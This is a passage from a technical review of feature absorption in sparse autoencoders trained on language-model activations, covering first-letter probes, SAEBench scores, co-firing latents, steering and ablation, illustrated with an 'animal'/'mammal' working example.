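Zhang and colleagues then tested public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160m, a small language model, on families of words from WordNet. They preregistered the measure and success criterion for their first test. For each of 50 families, they found the latent that fired most strongly on each word and calculated the share of words that had the family's most common top latent. A higher share was supposed to indicate collapse. They predicted that the share would be lower in families with a higher threshold, and required a rank correlation of −0.6 or below.

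The correlation was +0.41. Family size explains much of this. In a family of K words, the most common latent always accounts for at least 1/K of the words, so small families start from a higher share. The estimated threshold is also higher in small families, because Zhang and colleagues used K in place of k, the number of children present at once. Once they subtracted the 1/K baseline, the correlations were close to zero. The test also failed on Pythia-410m, a larger model, with a correlation of +0.49.

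They blame the measure only in part. The formula does not include the number of latents, so the autoencoder's width should not matter, but in their results it did. They take this as a sign that the theory may not apply to real autoencoders.

The replacement measure compares directions and ignores firing. It takes how well the decoder directions match the direction a family shares and subtracts how well, on average, they match the directions of its children. Zhang and colleagues developed it on the original 50 families, settled on a different way of estimating the shared direction for each of two layers, and then froze the procedure for a set of new families. These are its correlations with the estimated threshold, after controlling for family size:

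| Layer | Original families | New families |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.68 | −0.61 (75 families) |
| 11 | −0.93 | −0.91 (41 families) |

None of 500 random draws that replaced the children with words from other families gave a correlation as strong, so the result depends on real families and is not just a product of the choices made on the first set. No control matched word frequency, depth in the hierarchy, decoder length and similarity of wording all at once, so one of these could still contribute.

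The support for the theory is weaker than the correlations suggest. With family size held fixed, α²K/(K − 1) varies only with α², the estimated amount by which the children differ. The correlations show that when the children differ more, the decoder directions match them better relative to the shared direction. Other theories would predict that too, and the test provides little evidence about the factor k/(k − 1), which distinguishes this theory from them.

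Zhang and colleagues also added a family's shared direction to the model's activations at layer 6. The model's preference for the name of the parent category rose by a median of 0.052, and it fell by about as much when they reversed the direction. Random directions had almost no effect. Adding a child's direction had the same median effect as adding the parent's, which is expected if the child's vector contains the parent's. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a parent latent from a child latent.

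Zhang and colleagues also argue that hedging can't explain their results, because the median cosine between encoder and decoder was 0.94 for the most common top latent in each family. This does not follow, because hedging changes the encoder and decoder directions in the same way. In the single-latent example above, their cosine is exactly 1. A high cosine is better evidence against full absorption in the original sense, which gives a cosine of 0.71 in the working example.

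## Evidence from language models

Researchers can test for absorption without a list of a language model's true features. They pick a concept whose presence they can establish independently, confirm that the model represents it, and look for inputs on which the matching latent should fire but doesn't. Chanin and colleagues did this with the first letters of words, such as the S in "short", which can be labeled with certainty from spelling alone. Animals are harder to label, because whether "seal", "crane" or "mouse" refers to one depends on the surrounding text.

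### Probes and latents for first letters

Each prompt gives the first letters of a few words, such as "tartan" and "mirth", and the model must supply the first letter of another, such as "dog". Each test word is a single token that contains only English letters. Gemma-2-2B does well on this task with tokens of any length, so it evidently has first-letter information.

Chanin and colleagues trained one linear probe per letter on the activations at the test word, using 80% of the words. They ran the activations for the remaining 20% through autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and many levels of sparsity. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, clearly stood out, and a different selection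 method gave nearly the same results. A poor choice of latent is therefore unlikely to explain their findings.

No autoencoder matched the probes, and the kind of error depended on L0. At low L0, when few latents were active, the letter latents had high precision but low recall. They nearly always fired on words with the right letter but missed many such words. At high L0, they had low precision but high recall. Averaged over the alphabet, F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

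A parent concept's latent should have high precision and low recall if absorption occurs, but also if the latent fires only on the clearest cases. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know which other latents fire on the words it misses.

### The word "short"

In a layer 3 autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a prompt with several S words, it fires on all of them except "short". The probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the letter is present in the activation.

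Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead. It responds to variants of this one word, such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, so someone looking for spelling latents would probably overlook it. But it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 does on other words (5 × 0.12 = 0.6). In the working example, latent 6510 corresponds to the "animal" latent with a hole in its encoder, and latent 1085 to the "mammal" latent that supplies a + m.

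To test whether the model depends on this, Chanin and colleagues ablated each latent in turn and measured the score for S minus the average score for the other letters. They added back the autoencoder's reconstruction error so that only the ablation could change the output. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, which cuts the odds of S against a typical other letter by a factor of about 400. The effect of every other latent was well below 0.5.

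This result has two possible explanations. The model might get the letter from the small S component of latent 1085. Or it might use the rest of the latent to recognise the word "short" and then retrieve its spelling, in which case the S component could be irrelevant. Ablating the whole latent removes both the S component and the rest, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Chanin and colleagues therefore projected the probe direction out of latent 1085 and ablated the remainder. Because the latent's cosine with the probe is 0.12, the remainder has more than 99% of the original length, and ablating it removes nearly everything the latent encodes about "short" except its first letter. The effect disappeared. The model still answered S without the part that would have identified the word, which rules out the second explanation. The result also makes it hard to dismiss the small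 cosine as a chance overlap with no influence on the model.

An editing experiment gave results consistent with absorption. The researchers set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero, raised the latent for another letter to its usual strength, and checked whether the model changed its answer. In layers 7 to 9 the edit often worked with the best autoencoders, but the averages combined words whose answers changed completely with words whose answers didn't change at all. Absorption would produce this difference, because on a word like "short" the latent for "s" is already at zero and the information about the letter comes from somewhere else.

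### How often absorption happens

"Short" could be a rare exception, so Chanin and colleagues counted similar cases for every letter. They first had to separate absorption from harmless splitting. In one autoencoder for layer 0, for example, the letter L has two latents, one for words that start with a lowercase "l" and one for words that start with a capital. Neither covers the letter alone, but together they do. The count has four steps:

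1. Find the letter's main latents. Train a probe on the single best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and keep adding latents as long as each one raises F1 by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raised it by about 0.08.
2. Collect the words that the full linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
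3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on those words.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They expect similar results from any F1 threshold between 0.01 and 0.05, any lead between 0.5 and 3.0, and almost any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05.

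The rate was higher in wider autoencoders and in sparser ones. It varied widely from letter to letter and showed no clear trend across layers. The effect of width fits the theory, because a wider autoencoder can devote latents to more individual words. The theory also explains why the gaps look arbitrary, since whether the "starts with S" latent fires on a word depends on whether the autoencoder happens to have a latent for that word.

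Gemma Scope is one family of autoencoders on one family of models, so Chanin and colleagues also trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK autoencoders on the Llama model. They found absorption in all three sets.

The absorption rate is probably an undercount because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the missing component. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested a public autoencoder for Mistral-7B with a version of the first-letter test that also measures partial absorption. The letters' main latents failed completely in 17.0% of cases, but the average absorption score, which includes partial failures, was 66.1%.

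The ablation step also limits the test to layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, the model copies the letter from the test word to the end of the prompt, where it answers. In later layers, changing the activation at the test word has almost no effect on the output, so the measured absorption rate would fall to zero even if the autoencoders there absorbed just as much.

### Counting partial absorption

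Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, replaced ablation with a measurement that works at every layer. Let p be the unit direction of a letter's probe. On a given word, let M be the total amount of p that the letter's main latents add to the reconstruction, and let A be the total that other latents with a positive contribution add. If M is smaller than the amount of p in the model's own activation, the word's absorption score is

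A / (A + M)

and otherwise it is zero. The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

In the working example, take the probe for "animal" to be a, and use δ again for the share of the animal direction that has moved to the "mammal" latent. On a dog, M is 1 − δ and A is δ, so the score is δ. On a trout it is zero. Mammals make up 20% of the animals, so the two measures compare as follows, provided that fully absorbed mammals also pass the ablation test:

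| δ | Absorption rate | SAEBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

The new score detects partial absorption, but it can also be positive when there is none. A probe trained to separate animals from everything else may have a component along m, because its positive examples include mammals. Suppose the probe points along the average animal, a + 0.2m. Even with the intended latents, a and m, the "mammal" latent appears to contribute some "animal", and the score on a dog is 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17.

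Superposition can also raise the score. With the default settings, every active latent with any positive overlap with the probe counts as absorbing, while negative overlaps don't count. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have about 2,300 dimensions. If 60 unrelated latents pointed in random directions and fired as strongly as the main latent, their positive overlaps would add up to about 0.5, nearly as much as the 0.6 that latent 6510 contributes. But this effect should grow with the number of active latents, and Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption falls as that number (L0) rises. Chance overlap is therefore unlikely to explain the main trend, though it may inflate individual scores.

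They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types and compared them mostly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with L0 from 20 to 1,000. The standard ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty had more absorption than every other type. That fits the earlier calculation, in which an L1 penalty falls with each small step towards absorption while an L0 penalty falls only at the last step, but the standard autoencoder also did worst on several unrelated tests. Better reconstruction did not always come with less absorption. Gated autoencoders, for example, reconstructed activations better than p-anneal autoencoders but consistently absorbed more.

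Absorption got worse as width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, except in Matryoshka autoencoders, where it rose only slightly. Peng and colleagues predict that the trend eventually reverses. In their account, a small autoencoder has one latent for a whole family of concepts, a medium-sized one has a latent for each combination of parent and child but none that matches the parent, and a large enough one has separate latents for the parent and each child. The SAEBench comparison found no such reversal, but the widths it tested may be too small. The prediction also rests on a theorem that assumes no penalty for active latents, and absorption would still help a very wide autoencoder meet a tight limit on L0.

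Small differences between autoencoders' benchmark scores should be interpreted with caution. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAEBench measures and found that two of them should not be used to evaluate autoencoders. On several settings, the same four designs were trained three times, and a different design scored best each time. The audit excluded the absorption score because that score diagnoses one specific failure, so the audit neither confirms nor undermines the first-letter results. SAEBench's results for Pythia-160M also differed considerably from those for Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents spelling less well, which would leave less of a parent feature for latents to absorb.

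### From spelling to kinds of animal

SAEBench introduces absorption with the example of pigs and mammals, but tests it on first letters. "Short" implies "starts with S" because of its spelling, regardless of its meaning, since "brief" means nearly the same and starts with B.

The same theory covers both cases. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines both nesting and absorption in terms of sets of inputs. The word "short" is in the set of words that start with S, just as mammals are in the set of animals. The absorption proof uses only the firing pattern and the directions. If "animal" and "mammal" are linear features of a model, the first-letter results are a good reason to expect absorption between them.

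But the amount could differ, because the shared component is much smaller in the spelling case. If the decoder direction of latent 1085 is the model's whole vector for "short", a cosine of 0.12 means the rest of the vector is about eight times as long as the letter component. Shang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.72 between a category and its parent, which makes the two parts about equally long. These numbers come from different methods, so the comparison is only rough.

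When the parent's strength varies independently of the child's, merging the two adds a squared error proportional to the square of the length of the parent's part. For vectors of equal total length, the same percentage variation therefore adds about 36 times as much squared error at a cosine of 0.72 as at 0.12 (0.72²/0.12² = 36). On this reasoning, absorbing "animal" adds more error than absorbing a first letter, and absorption between kinds of animal might more often be partial.

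Few studies have tested taxonomic concepts directly. Dalili and Mahdavi extended the absorption measurement to ten families of words: weekdays, months, seasons, numbers, colours, directions, countries, US cities, languages and animals. They used natural text containing members of each family, and autoencoders with 24,576 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. An autoencoder does well if its main latents for a family account for the family's direction on every member, and badly if latents for other things account for it instead.

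Dalili and Mahdavi trained three established types of sparse autoencoder (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka), and average absorption across the families was between 46% and 55% for these. Their own design, which gives each concept several dimensions, scored lower. On first letters, one of the three established types scored 25.3%, about half the family scores. So in this model absorption was not weaker for meaning than for spelling, contrary to what one would expect from the argument about the size of the shared component.

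The result is only limited evidence about "mammal" and "animal". Only one of the ten families consists of animals, and the test has no level between "animal" and its members, so it does not compare "dog" with "mammal". The score measures contributions to the reconstruction, which doesn't show which latents the model depends on. It is also noisy. One type's average of 52.7% had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points over three training runs.

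Some families may not be the nested concepts the theory assumes, either. Months, for example, form a ring in the activations of Mistral-7B, and moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. No single latent can represent a position on a ring, so an autoencoder will use many latents for months whether or not there is a separate "month" direction to absorb. Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents in a public Mistral autoencoder that each fired on at least 20% of occurrences of some month's name and on less than 1% of other tokens. This is clear evidence of splitting, but by itself it does not show that a general "month" latent exists and fails to fire on some months.

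Bussmann and others, cited by Chanin and colleagues, trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first one and found that a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A latent for a specific thing can therefore contain general concepts based on meaning as well as on spelling. Absorption also requires that a "physicist" latent fail to fire on "Einstein", and the breakdown does not show whether this happened. The WordNet tests by Zhang and colleagues don't show this either, because they were about collapse, and the preregistered one failed.

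*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) starts from the latents and looks for pairs in which one fires only where the other does. Its findings suggest that such pairs seldom reflect a taxonomy. It counts a link between two latents as taxonomic if at least half of the top eight items for one are also among the top eight for the other. By this criterion, more than 95% of the links were merely predictive, meaning that one latent's firing helped to predict where the other would fire. The criterion is strict, though. If the top eight items for an "animal" latent were all fish and birds, the link from "mammal" to "animal" would count as predictive even though every mammal is an animal.

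In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders for images, where a typical pair is the parent concept "tennis" and its child "tennis racket". They measured how often the parent's latent fires when the child's does, and how the strengths of the two activations are correlated. A negative correlation would indicate what they call soft absorption, in which the child's latent suppresses the parent's more as it fires more strongly. They found that both soft and complete absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies.

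These concepts are based on meaning, but the evidence comes from vision models, and the measurements need a list of parent and child concepts in advance. Some methods build that list from latents that tend to fire together. These methods would miss a fully absorbed pair, because its "animal" and "mammal" latents never fire on the same input.

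## What two latents firing on the same input do and do not show

When latents labelled "animal" and "mammal" both fire on "dog", full absorption has not occurred, because it would leave the "animal" latent at zero. The autoencoder may have learned a and m as separate directions, as intended, but at least three other explanations fit. They differ in the angle between the two decoder directions, in how closely each latent's encoder direction matches its decoder direction, and in how strongly the latents fire.

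### Four explanations

The "animal" latent fires as strongly on a dog as on a trout if it supplies the vector a, the "mammal" latent supplies the difference vector m, their decoder directions are at right angles, and each encoder direction matches its decoder direction.

Under partial absorption, the "mammal" latent supplies m and most of a, and the "animal" latent fires weakly to supply the rest of a. The two decoder directions then overlap, and each latent's encoder and decoder directions differ. The "animal" latent fires much less strongly on a dog than on a trout.

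Hedging can also produce the pattern. Suppose the autoencoder has no latent for m. The "animal" latent mixes in some of m, and the latent labelled "mammal" represents a related concept such as "pet" but fires most strongly on passages about dogs and cats. Pets are often mammals, so this latent probably contains some of m too, which makes the two decoder directions overlap slightly. Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder directions in the same way, so they still match. The "animal" latent fires more strongly on a dog than on a trout, whereas under partial absorption it would fire more weakly on the dog.

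The "mammal" latent may also stand for a concept that tends to occur with animals, such as fur. On "dog", the activations would look the same as in the intended solution. The difference shows only on other inputs, such as a passage about a coat, where a latent for fur also fires.

| Explanation | Cosine between the decoder directions | Cosine between each latent's encoder and decoder | "Animal" latent on a trout | "Animal" latent on a dog | "Mammal" latent on a dog |
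|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and difference vector | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial absorption | 0.62 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Hedging | slightly above 0 | about 1 | 0.97 | 1.20 | varies |
| Co-occurring concepts | about 0 | about 1 | 1 | 1 | about 1 |

The values for partial absorption come from a toy experiment described below. Those for hedging come from the earlier single-latent example, and adding a second latent would change them somewhat. In a real autoencoder, superposition also makes encoder and decoder directions differ, and words that often appear together can have overlapping directions in the model itself. The contrasts between rows are therefore more reliable than the exact numbers.

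Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often each pair of latents fired on the same token in autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b, and compared this with the count expected if the two fired independently. Most latents were independent, but a small fraction formed clusters that fired together more often than expected. Wider autoencoders had fewer and smaller clusters.

Their case studies suggest two more reasons for latents to fire together. In one cluster on Gemma-2-2b, a latent for "some of" and a latent for "all of" both fire on phrases with meanings in between. The phrase tends to be "many of" when the "some of" latent is stronger and "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger, so their relative strengths also carry meaning. In a cluster on GPT-2 small, latents for different uses of "how" fire together when the use is unclear, as in "how I train you", which could be part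 of a question or a statement. A weakly firing latent can therefore indicate a matter of degree or an uncertain reading, although under partial absorption it indicates neither.

### Weak firing as a correction

The toy experiments on absorption described so far kept every feature at strength 1. Chanin and colleagues repeated the one with four features but let the parent's strength vary around 1. The child still occurred only with the parent. They report these values:

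| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent hardly changes as the parent's strength falls, while the parent's latent drops by the same amount as the parent.

This happens because the child's latent can add the parent a and the difference vector m only in a fixed ratio, so it can't follow changes in one relative to the other. The parent's latent supplies the remainder. The L1 penalty is lower than for the intended solution because the two latents' values add up to 1.49, rather than 2, on an input with both features at full strength.

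The paper does not break these values down further, but we can infer how much of a each latent supplies if we assume that decoder directions have length 1, that the parent's latent points along a, and that the decoder's constant vector is zero. The child's latent then has to supply all of m. Since it fires at 1.27, the m component of its decoder direction must be 1/1.27 ≈ 0.79, which leaves √(1 − 0.79²) ≈ 0.62 for the a component. The child's latent therefore adds

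1.27 × 0.62 ≈ 0.78

of a, and the parent's latent adds the missing 0.22. The third row fits as well, since 0.78 + 0.12 = 0.90. In the fourth row the child's latent alone supplies slightly more than the 0.75 required. The parent's latent can't go below zero to correct this, so it stays off.

The weak firing is a correction and does not measure how strongly the concept is present. In the second row, "animal" is present at full strength, but its latent fires at 0.22. A passage with "animal" at strength 0.22 and no "mammal" would produce the same value. An encoder direction of a − 0.78m gives all four values of the "animal" latent, so this solution belongs to the family in the absorption proof, with δ at about 0.78.

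How often the parent's latent misses a mammal entirely depends on how much the parent's strength varies. The paper gives a variance of 0.1, while *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, an earlier post on the same experiments, gives a standard deviation of 0.1. If the strength is normally distributed and the latent doesn't fire below 0.78, it misses about 24% of mammals with the first figure and 1–2% with the second.

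The post's run also shows how much the calculation depends on its assumptions. When both features are at full strength, the two latents fire at 1.37 and 0.20. The same method then gives 1.14 of a, which is 0.14 too high. The parent's latent also fires at 1.14 on the parent alone. A decoder constant of −0.14a would explain both discrepancies, but the post does not report the constants.

Partial absorption does not require one concept to imply the other. It also appeared when 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, much as fur usually comes with an animal but sometimes with a coat. In the run Chanin and colleagues report, the child's latent fired at 1.05 and the parent's at 0.67 when both features were present. By the same calculation, the child's latent supplies 0.32 of *a* and the parent's supplies 0.67, which add up to almost exactly 1. The cosine between the decoder directions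 is only about 0.30.

The child's latent fired at 0.95 on the child alone. Its decoder direction now contains some *a* that the input does not, which leaves a squared error of about 0.09. A stronger sparsity penalty can outweigh this error and turn the parent's latent off, so whether two latents fire together depends partly on the autoencoder's training.

### When one latent never fires without the other

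Every mammal is an animal, so a correct "mammal" latent should never fire without the "animal" latent. Researchers often search for nested pairs by calculating the share of the child latent's firings on which the parent latent also fires, and accept the pair if the share exceeds a threshold. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, call this activation coverage and argue that it is necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child relationship.

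They found two kinds of false match, mainly in their own autoencoder for GPT-2 small. One latent fired on 20% of the test tokens but had no meaning they could identify. Its decoder direction lay close to the direction along which the activations vary most. Many interpretable latents had perfect coverage because they fired only when it did, but they shared no meaning with it.

The second kind arises from weak firing. A latent for expressions of time, such as weekdays and "morning", had three apparent children with perfect coverage. Two fired on special cases of time. The third fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", where the "time" latent also happened to fire at low values. Coverage counts any value above zero as firing, so this pair scored the same as the other two.

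In this autoencoder, a child latent can fire only if its assigned parent does, so the design may explain some of the perfect scores. But Cao and colleagues also found a false match with 98% coverage in a Matryoshka autoencoder, which has no such rule. In a TopK autoencoder, however, all five apparent children of one latent were related to it. Across a larger sample from TopK autoencoders, pairs with higher coverage also tended to pass a separate test of meaning.

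For this test, Cao and colleagues train a linear probe to pick out the tokens on which the child's latent fires. They take the dot product of the probe's direction with each of the two decoder directions and use the smaller product as the score. The "time" latent scored well with its two genuine children and poorly with the political one.

The score depends on which direction the probe learns. In the working example, the average mammal is a + m and the average of all other inputs is about 0.21a. A probe along the difference, 0.79a + m, has a cosine of 0.62 with a. But a probe along m also separates mammals perfectly from everything else, and its cosine with a is zero. With that probe, the "animal" latent would fail the test even though it is the true parent.

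Similar directions are not sufficient either. Among the other latents, the one with the decoder direction closest to the probe for a "Monday" latent was a latent for numerical prefixes, which fires on tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly". The "time" latent's direction was farther from the probe. Cao and colleagues therefore require both coverage and a high score.

Nested concepts require coverage only if both latents match their labels. Under full absorption, the concepts are nested but the coverage of their latents is zero. For first-letter concepts, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* compared the sets of tokens on which parent and absorbing latents fire, and found no case where the absorbing latent's set lay inside the parent's. One latent fired on 4,379 tokens, of which only 56% began with S. The concept "short" implies "starts with S", but the latent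 that replaces the parent on a given word may respond to something broader, such as the letters "st".

### Naming and detecting

The passages on which a latent fires most strongly can suggest the wrong name for it. A partially absorbed "animal" latent fires at 1 on trout and 0.22 on dogs, so its top passages contain no mammals. The top passages of a hedged "animal" latent may contain only mammals. Passages from the whole range of firing strengths would include dogs in both cases, but would not explain why the strengths differ.

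In an autoencoder for the first layer of GPT-2 small, Clarke and colleagues found one latent for each day of the week and an eighth that also fired mainly on "Tuesday". When a day's token had no space in front of it, the eighth latent fired together with that day's latent, and about as strongly, so it seems to mark the missing space. Even a careful reader of its top passages would probably mistake it for a duplicate "Tuesday" latent, because its role is visible only alongside the other seven.

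Under partial absorption, a latent's firing strength is also a poor way to detect a concept. A detector that requires the "animal" latent to exceed 0.5 misses ordinary dogs, although the latent fires on them. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 recovers most dogs but also lets in passages where "animal" is barely present. Chanin and colleagues consider such gaps particularly important when a detector must catch every instance of a behaviour, such as bias or deception. In the toy example, a better measure is the total *a* contributed by all active latents, which is 1 on both trout and dog.

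### Ablation, steering and circuits

Suppose a researcher tries to remove "animal" from the model by ablating the "animal" latent. With the intended latents, this reduces the reconstruction for a dog to m. With the partially absorbed latents, it removes only 0.22a and leaves 0.78a + m. If the model still predicts that the dog breathes, the researcher may wrongly conclude that this prediction doesn't depend on "animal". Ablating the "mammal" latent removes too much, as it does under full absorption. To remove a itself, the researcher has to project it out of the activation.

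Steering means adding a latent's decoder direction to an activation to change what the model does. To turn a trout into a dog in the working example, it is enough to add m. The partially absorbed "mammal" latent, added at its usual strength of 1.27, gives

a + (0.78a + m) = 1.78a + m

which counts most of "animal" twice. The edit comes out right only if the "animal" latent falls from 1 to 0.22 at the same time. Adding both latents at full strength to an activation without an animal has the same fault. How the model responds to too much "animal" is a separate question, which the geometry can't answer.

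Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive an upper limit on such side effects, assuming that the model reads each concept with a dot product along its decoder direction. Changing one latent by δ adds an amount to the limit that grows with δ² times the sum of the squared cosines between its decoder direction and all the others. In this sum, the term for the other latent in the pair is 0 for the intended "animal" and "mammal" latents and 0.62² ≈ 0.38 for the partially absorbed pair. The actual side effects can be smaller than the limit.

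Miller and colleagues tested whether less overlap helps by training autoencoders with a penalty on overlapping decoder directions, then adapting Gemma 2 2B to work with them. In one edit, they replaced the latent for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" while the model solved a word problem. The model wrote about Aquaman and still found the right answer. The researchers report that the penalty made edits more isolated and preserved the model's accuracy on mathematical problems.

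Orthogonal decoder directions do not guarantee that two latents can be steered independently. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that correlation-based measures generally can't establish that concepts are independent when steered. An edit can also affect unintended concepts even if the edits for different concepts act on separate subspaces. Two latents with a decoder cosine of zero could still interfere when later layers combine their contributions.

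Absorption also affects circuit diagrams, which show how groups of latents together produce an output. Suppose the model uses the "animal" direction to predict that something breathes. A diagram for "trout" shows a link from the "animal" latent. A diagram for "dog" shows a strong link from the "mammal" latent and a weak one from "animal", and researchers may drop the weak link to simplify the diagram. If birds and reptiles have similar latents, one mechanism looks like several across the diagrams. Chanin and colleagues expect that describing a model's behaviour may take far more latents than it first seems.

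### Ways to tell the explanations apart

The weakest check compares how often two latents fire together with how often they would by chance. It needs no labels, but it misses fully absorbed pairs. Clarke and colleagues may have found such a case when they trained a probe for the number words from "one" to "ten" on Gemma-2-2b. A latent for "one" had the decoder direction closest to the probe, but it rarely fired with the latents for other numbers. They suggest absorption may be the reason.

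The measure of co-firing also matters. Clarke and colleagues divided the number of tokens on which both latents fired by the number on which at least one did. This gives only 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 for the intended "animal" and "mammal" latents, even though "mammal" never fires without "animal". In GPT-2 small, they also ignored activations below 1.5, which reduces noise but could discard the weak firing of a partially absorbed parent latent.

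The cosine between two latents' decoder directions helps show what the latents contribute, but a value near zero is consistent with three of the four explanations in the table. For pairs with perfect coverage, Cao and colleagues measured an average absolute cosine of 0.060 in a TopK autoencoder and 0.044 in their own design. Random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have cosines of around 0.036. The low averages could mean that children's latents supply difference vectors, but selecting pairs by coverage alone also includes unrelated pairs, which would have low cosines anyway.

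A high cosine between two latents is not conclusive either, because sibling latents along a + m and a + b also overlap. Comparing each latent's encoder and decoder directions can help, though superposition can affect the comparison. For first letters, the absorbing latents usually had a cosine of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the letter's probe, so a search for large overlaps would miss them.

With labelled examples, researchers can use k-sparse probing, which trains a probe on only a few latents. Chanin and colleagues used it to find each letter's main latents, and treated it as a sign of splitting if adding another latent raised F1 by more than 0.03.

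In the working example, this test would mistake full absorption for splitting. The "animal" latent alone finds 80% of animals with no false positives, for an F1 of 0.89, and adding the "mammal" latent raises F1 to 1. A child latent has to cover about 6% of the parent's occurrences to raise F1 by 0.03. The absorbing latents in *A Geometric View* were far narrower, each covering about 1% of the tokens that the parent's latent missed. Partial absorption could also avoid being mistaken for splitting, because a probe can recognise a dog even from a value of 0.22.

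A linear probe on the model's activations independently tests whether the concept is present. Researchers can also measure how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes, as in SAEBench. With a probe along a, the partially absorbed latents contribute 22% and 78% when the input is a dog. Chanin and colleagues suggest counting a case as absorption if the main latent's share is below one threshold and the other latents' share is above another.

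The probe doesn't show why a latent failed to fire. *A Geometric View* examined Indonesian verbs whose first letter the probe identified correctly but the parent's latent missed. Only 1 of 84 verbs with one prefix and 6 of 243 with another were cases of absorption. In the rest, the model encoded the first letter weakly, and no other latent replaced the missing one. Across autoencoders, the share of tokens that the parent's latent missed correlated at only 0.15 with the absorption rate. The correlation rose to 0.95 when counting only misses on which another latent associated with the letter fired.

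Ablation after projection, which Chanin and colleagues used on "short", tests whether the model uses the shared component. For "dog", one would ablate the "mammal" latent once with its *a* component and once without it, and check each time whether the model still predicts that a dog breathes. This gives stronger evidence than the earlier checks, but it needs a reliable direction for *a* and a prompt that elicits the prediction. It can also miss a component that several latents share, and, like the absorption rate, it does not work in later layers.

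A second autoencoder, trained on a nearby layer, could in principle reveal absorption without labels. Suppose it has separate latents for a and m. Ablating a fully absorbed "mammal" latent in the first autoencoder changes both, while ablating the "animal" latent on a trout changes only the one for a. The two ablated latents therefore share an effect even though they never fire together. This shared effect disappears if the second autoencoder has absorbed a in the same way. In a trial on Gemma-2-2b, the method did not separate absorbed pairs from other pairs. It can also give false matches, since latents for "Barack" and "Obama" would have similar effects and never fire on the same token.

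## Whether a merged latent is a mistake

Calling absorption an error assumes that some other result would have been correct. Under full absorption, the "mammal" latent has the decoder direction a + m, which is the concept vector for "mammal" in the geometry of Park and colleagues. The decoder is therefore correct if the whole vector represents the concept, but it includes an extra a if "mammal" contributes only m.

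The dispute is mainly about the decoder, because the encoder's behavior is harder to defend. The "animal" latent's encoder direction, a − m, keeps it from firing on mammals, which is an error if an "animal" latent should fire on all animals. One could rename the latent "animals without a latent of their own", but its meaning would then depend on which other latents the autoencoder happened to learn. Chanin and colleagues studied a latent for words starting with S that did not fire on "short", and "starts with S but is not 'short'" is an unlikely concept for a language model to have.

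### Additive parts

Most research on absorption treats the additive parts, a and m, as the features and a + m as a mixture. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, sets the goal of matching each latent to one true feature and calls latents that mix features "broken".

Its best evidence comes from features that are not nested. The data had four features at right angles, each present on 20% of inputs independently of the others, and the L1 autoencoder had eight latents. Ideally it would have used four latents, but it used six. One of the extra latents duplicated a feature, and the other was used for inputs that contained two particular features together. On those inputs, the separate latents for the two features stayed off.

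These two features were unrelated and coincided on only 4% of inputs. Merging them saves one active latent each time they coincide, which lowers the average number of active latents per input from 0.80 to 0.76. If the penalty can produce a merged latent for unrelated features, a merged latent for "mammal" is not evidence that the model stores "mammal" as a unit. The toy data were also easy, with known features and no superposition, so if a sparse autoencoder fails on them, it is hard to trust what it finds in a language model.

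One objection is that the experimenter chooses the "true" features in a toy experiment, while the autoencoder receives only activations. The working example's data could also come from two features that never occur together: "other animal", with vector a, in 20% of inputs, and "mammal", with vector a + m, in 5%. The activations and their frequencies would be the same. Under this description, the fully absorbed autoencoder is perfect, because it has one latent for each feature and the right decoder direction for both.

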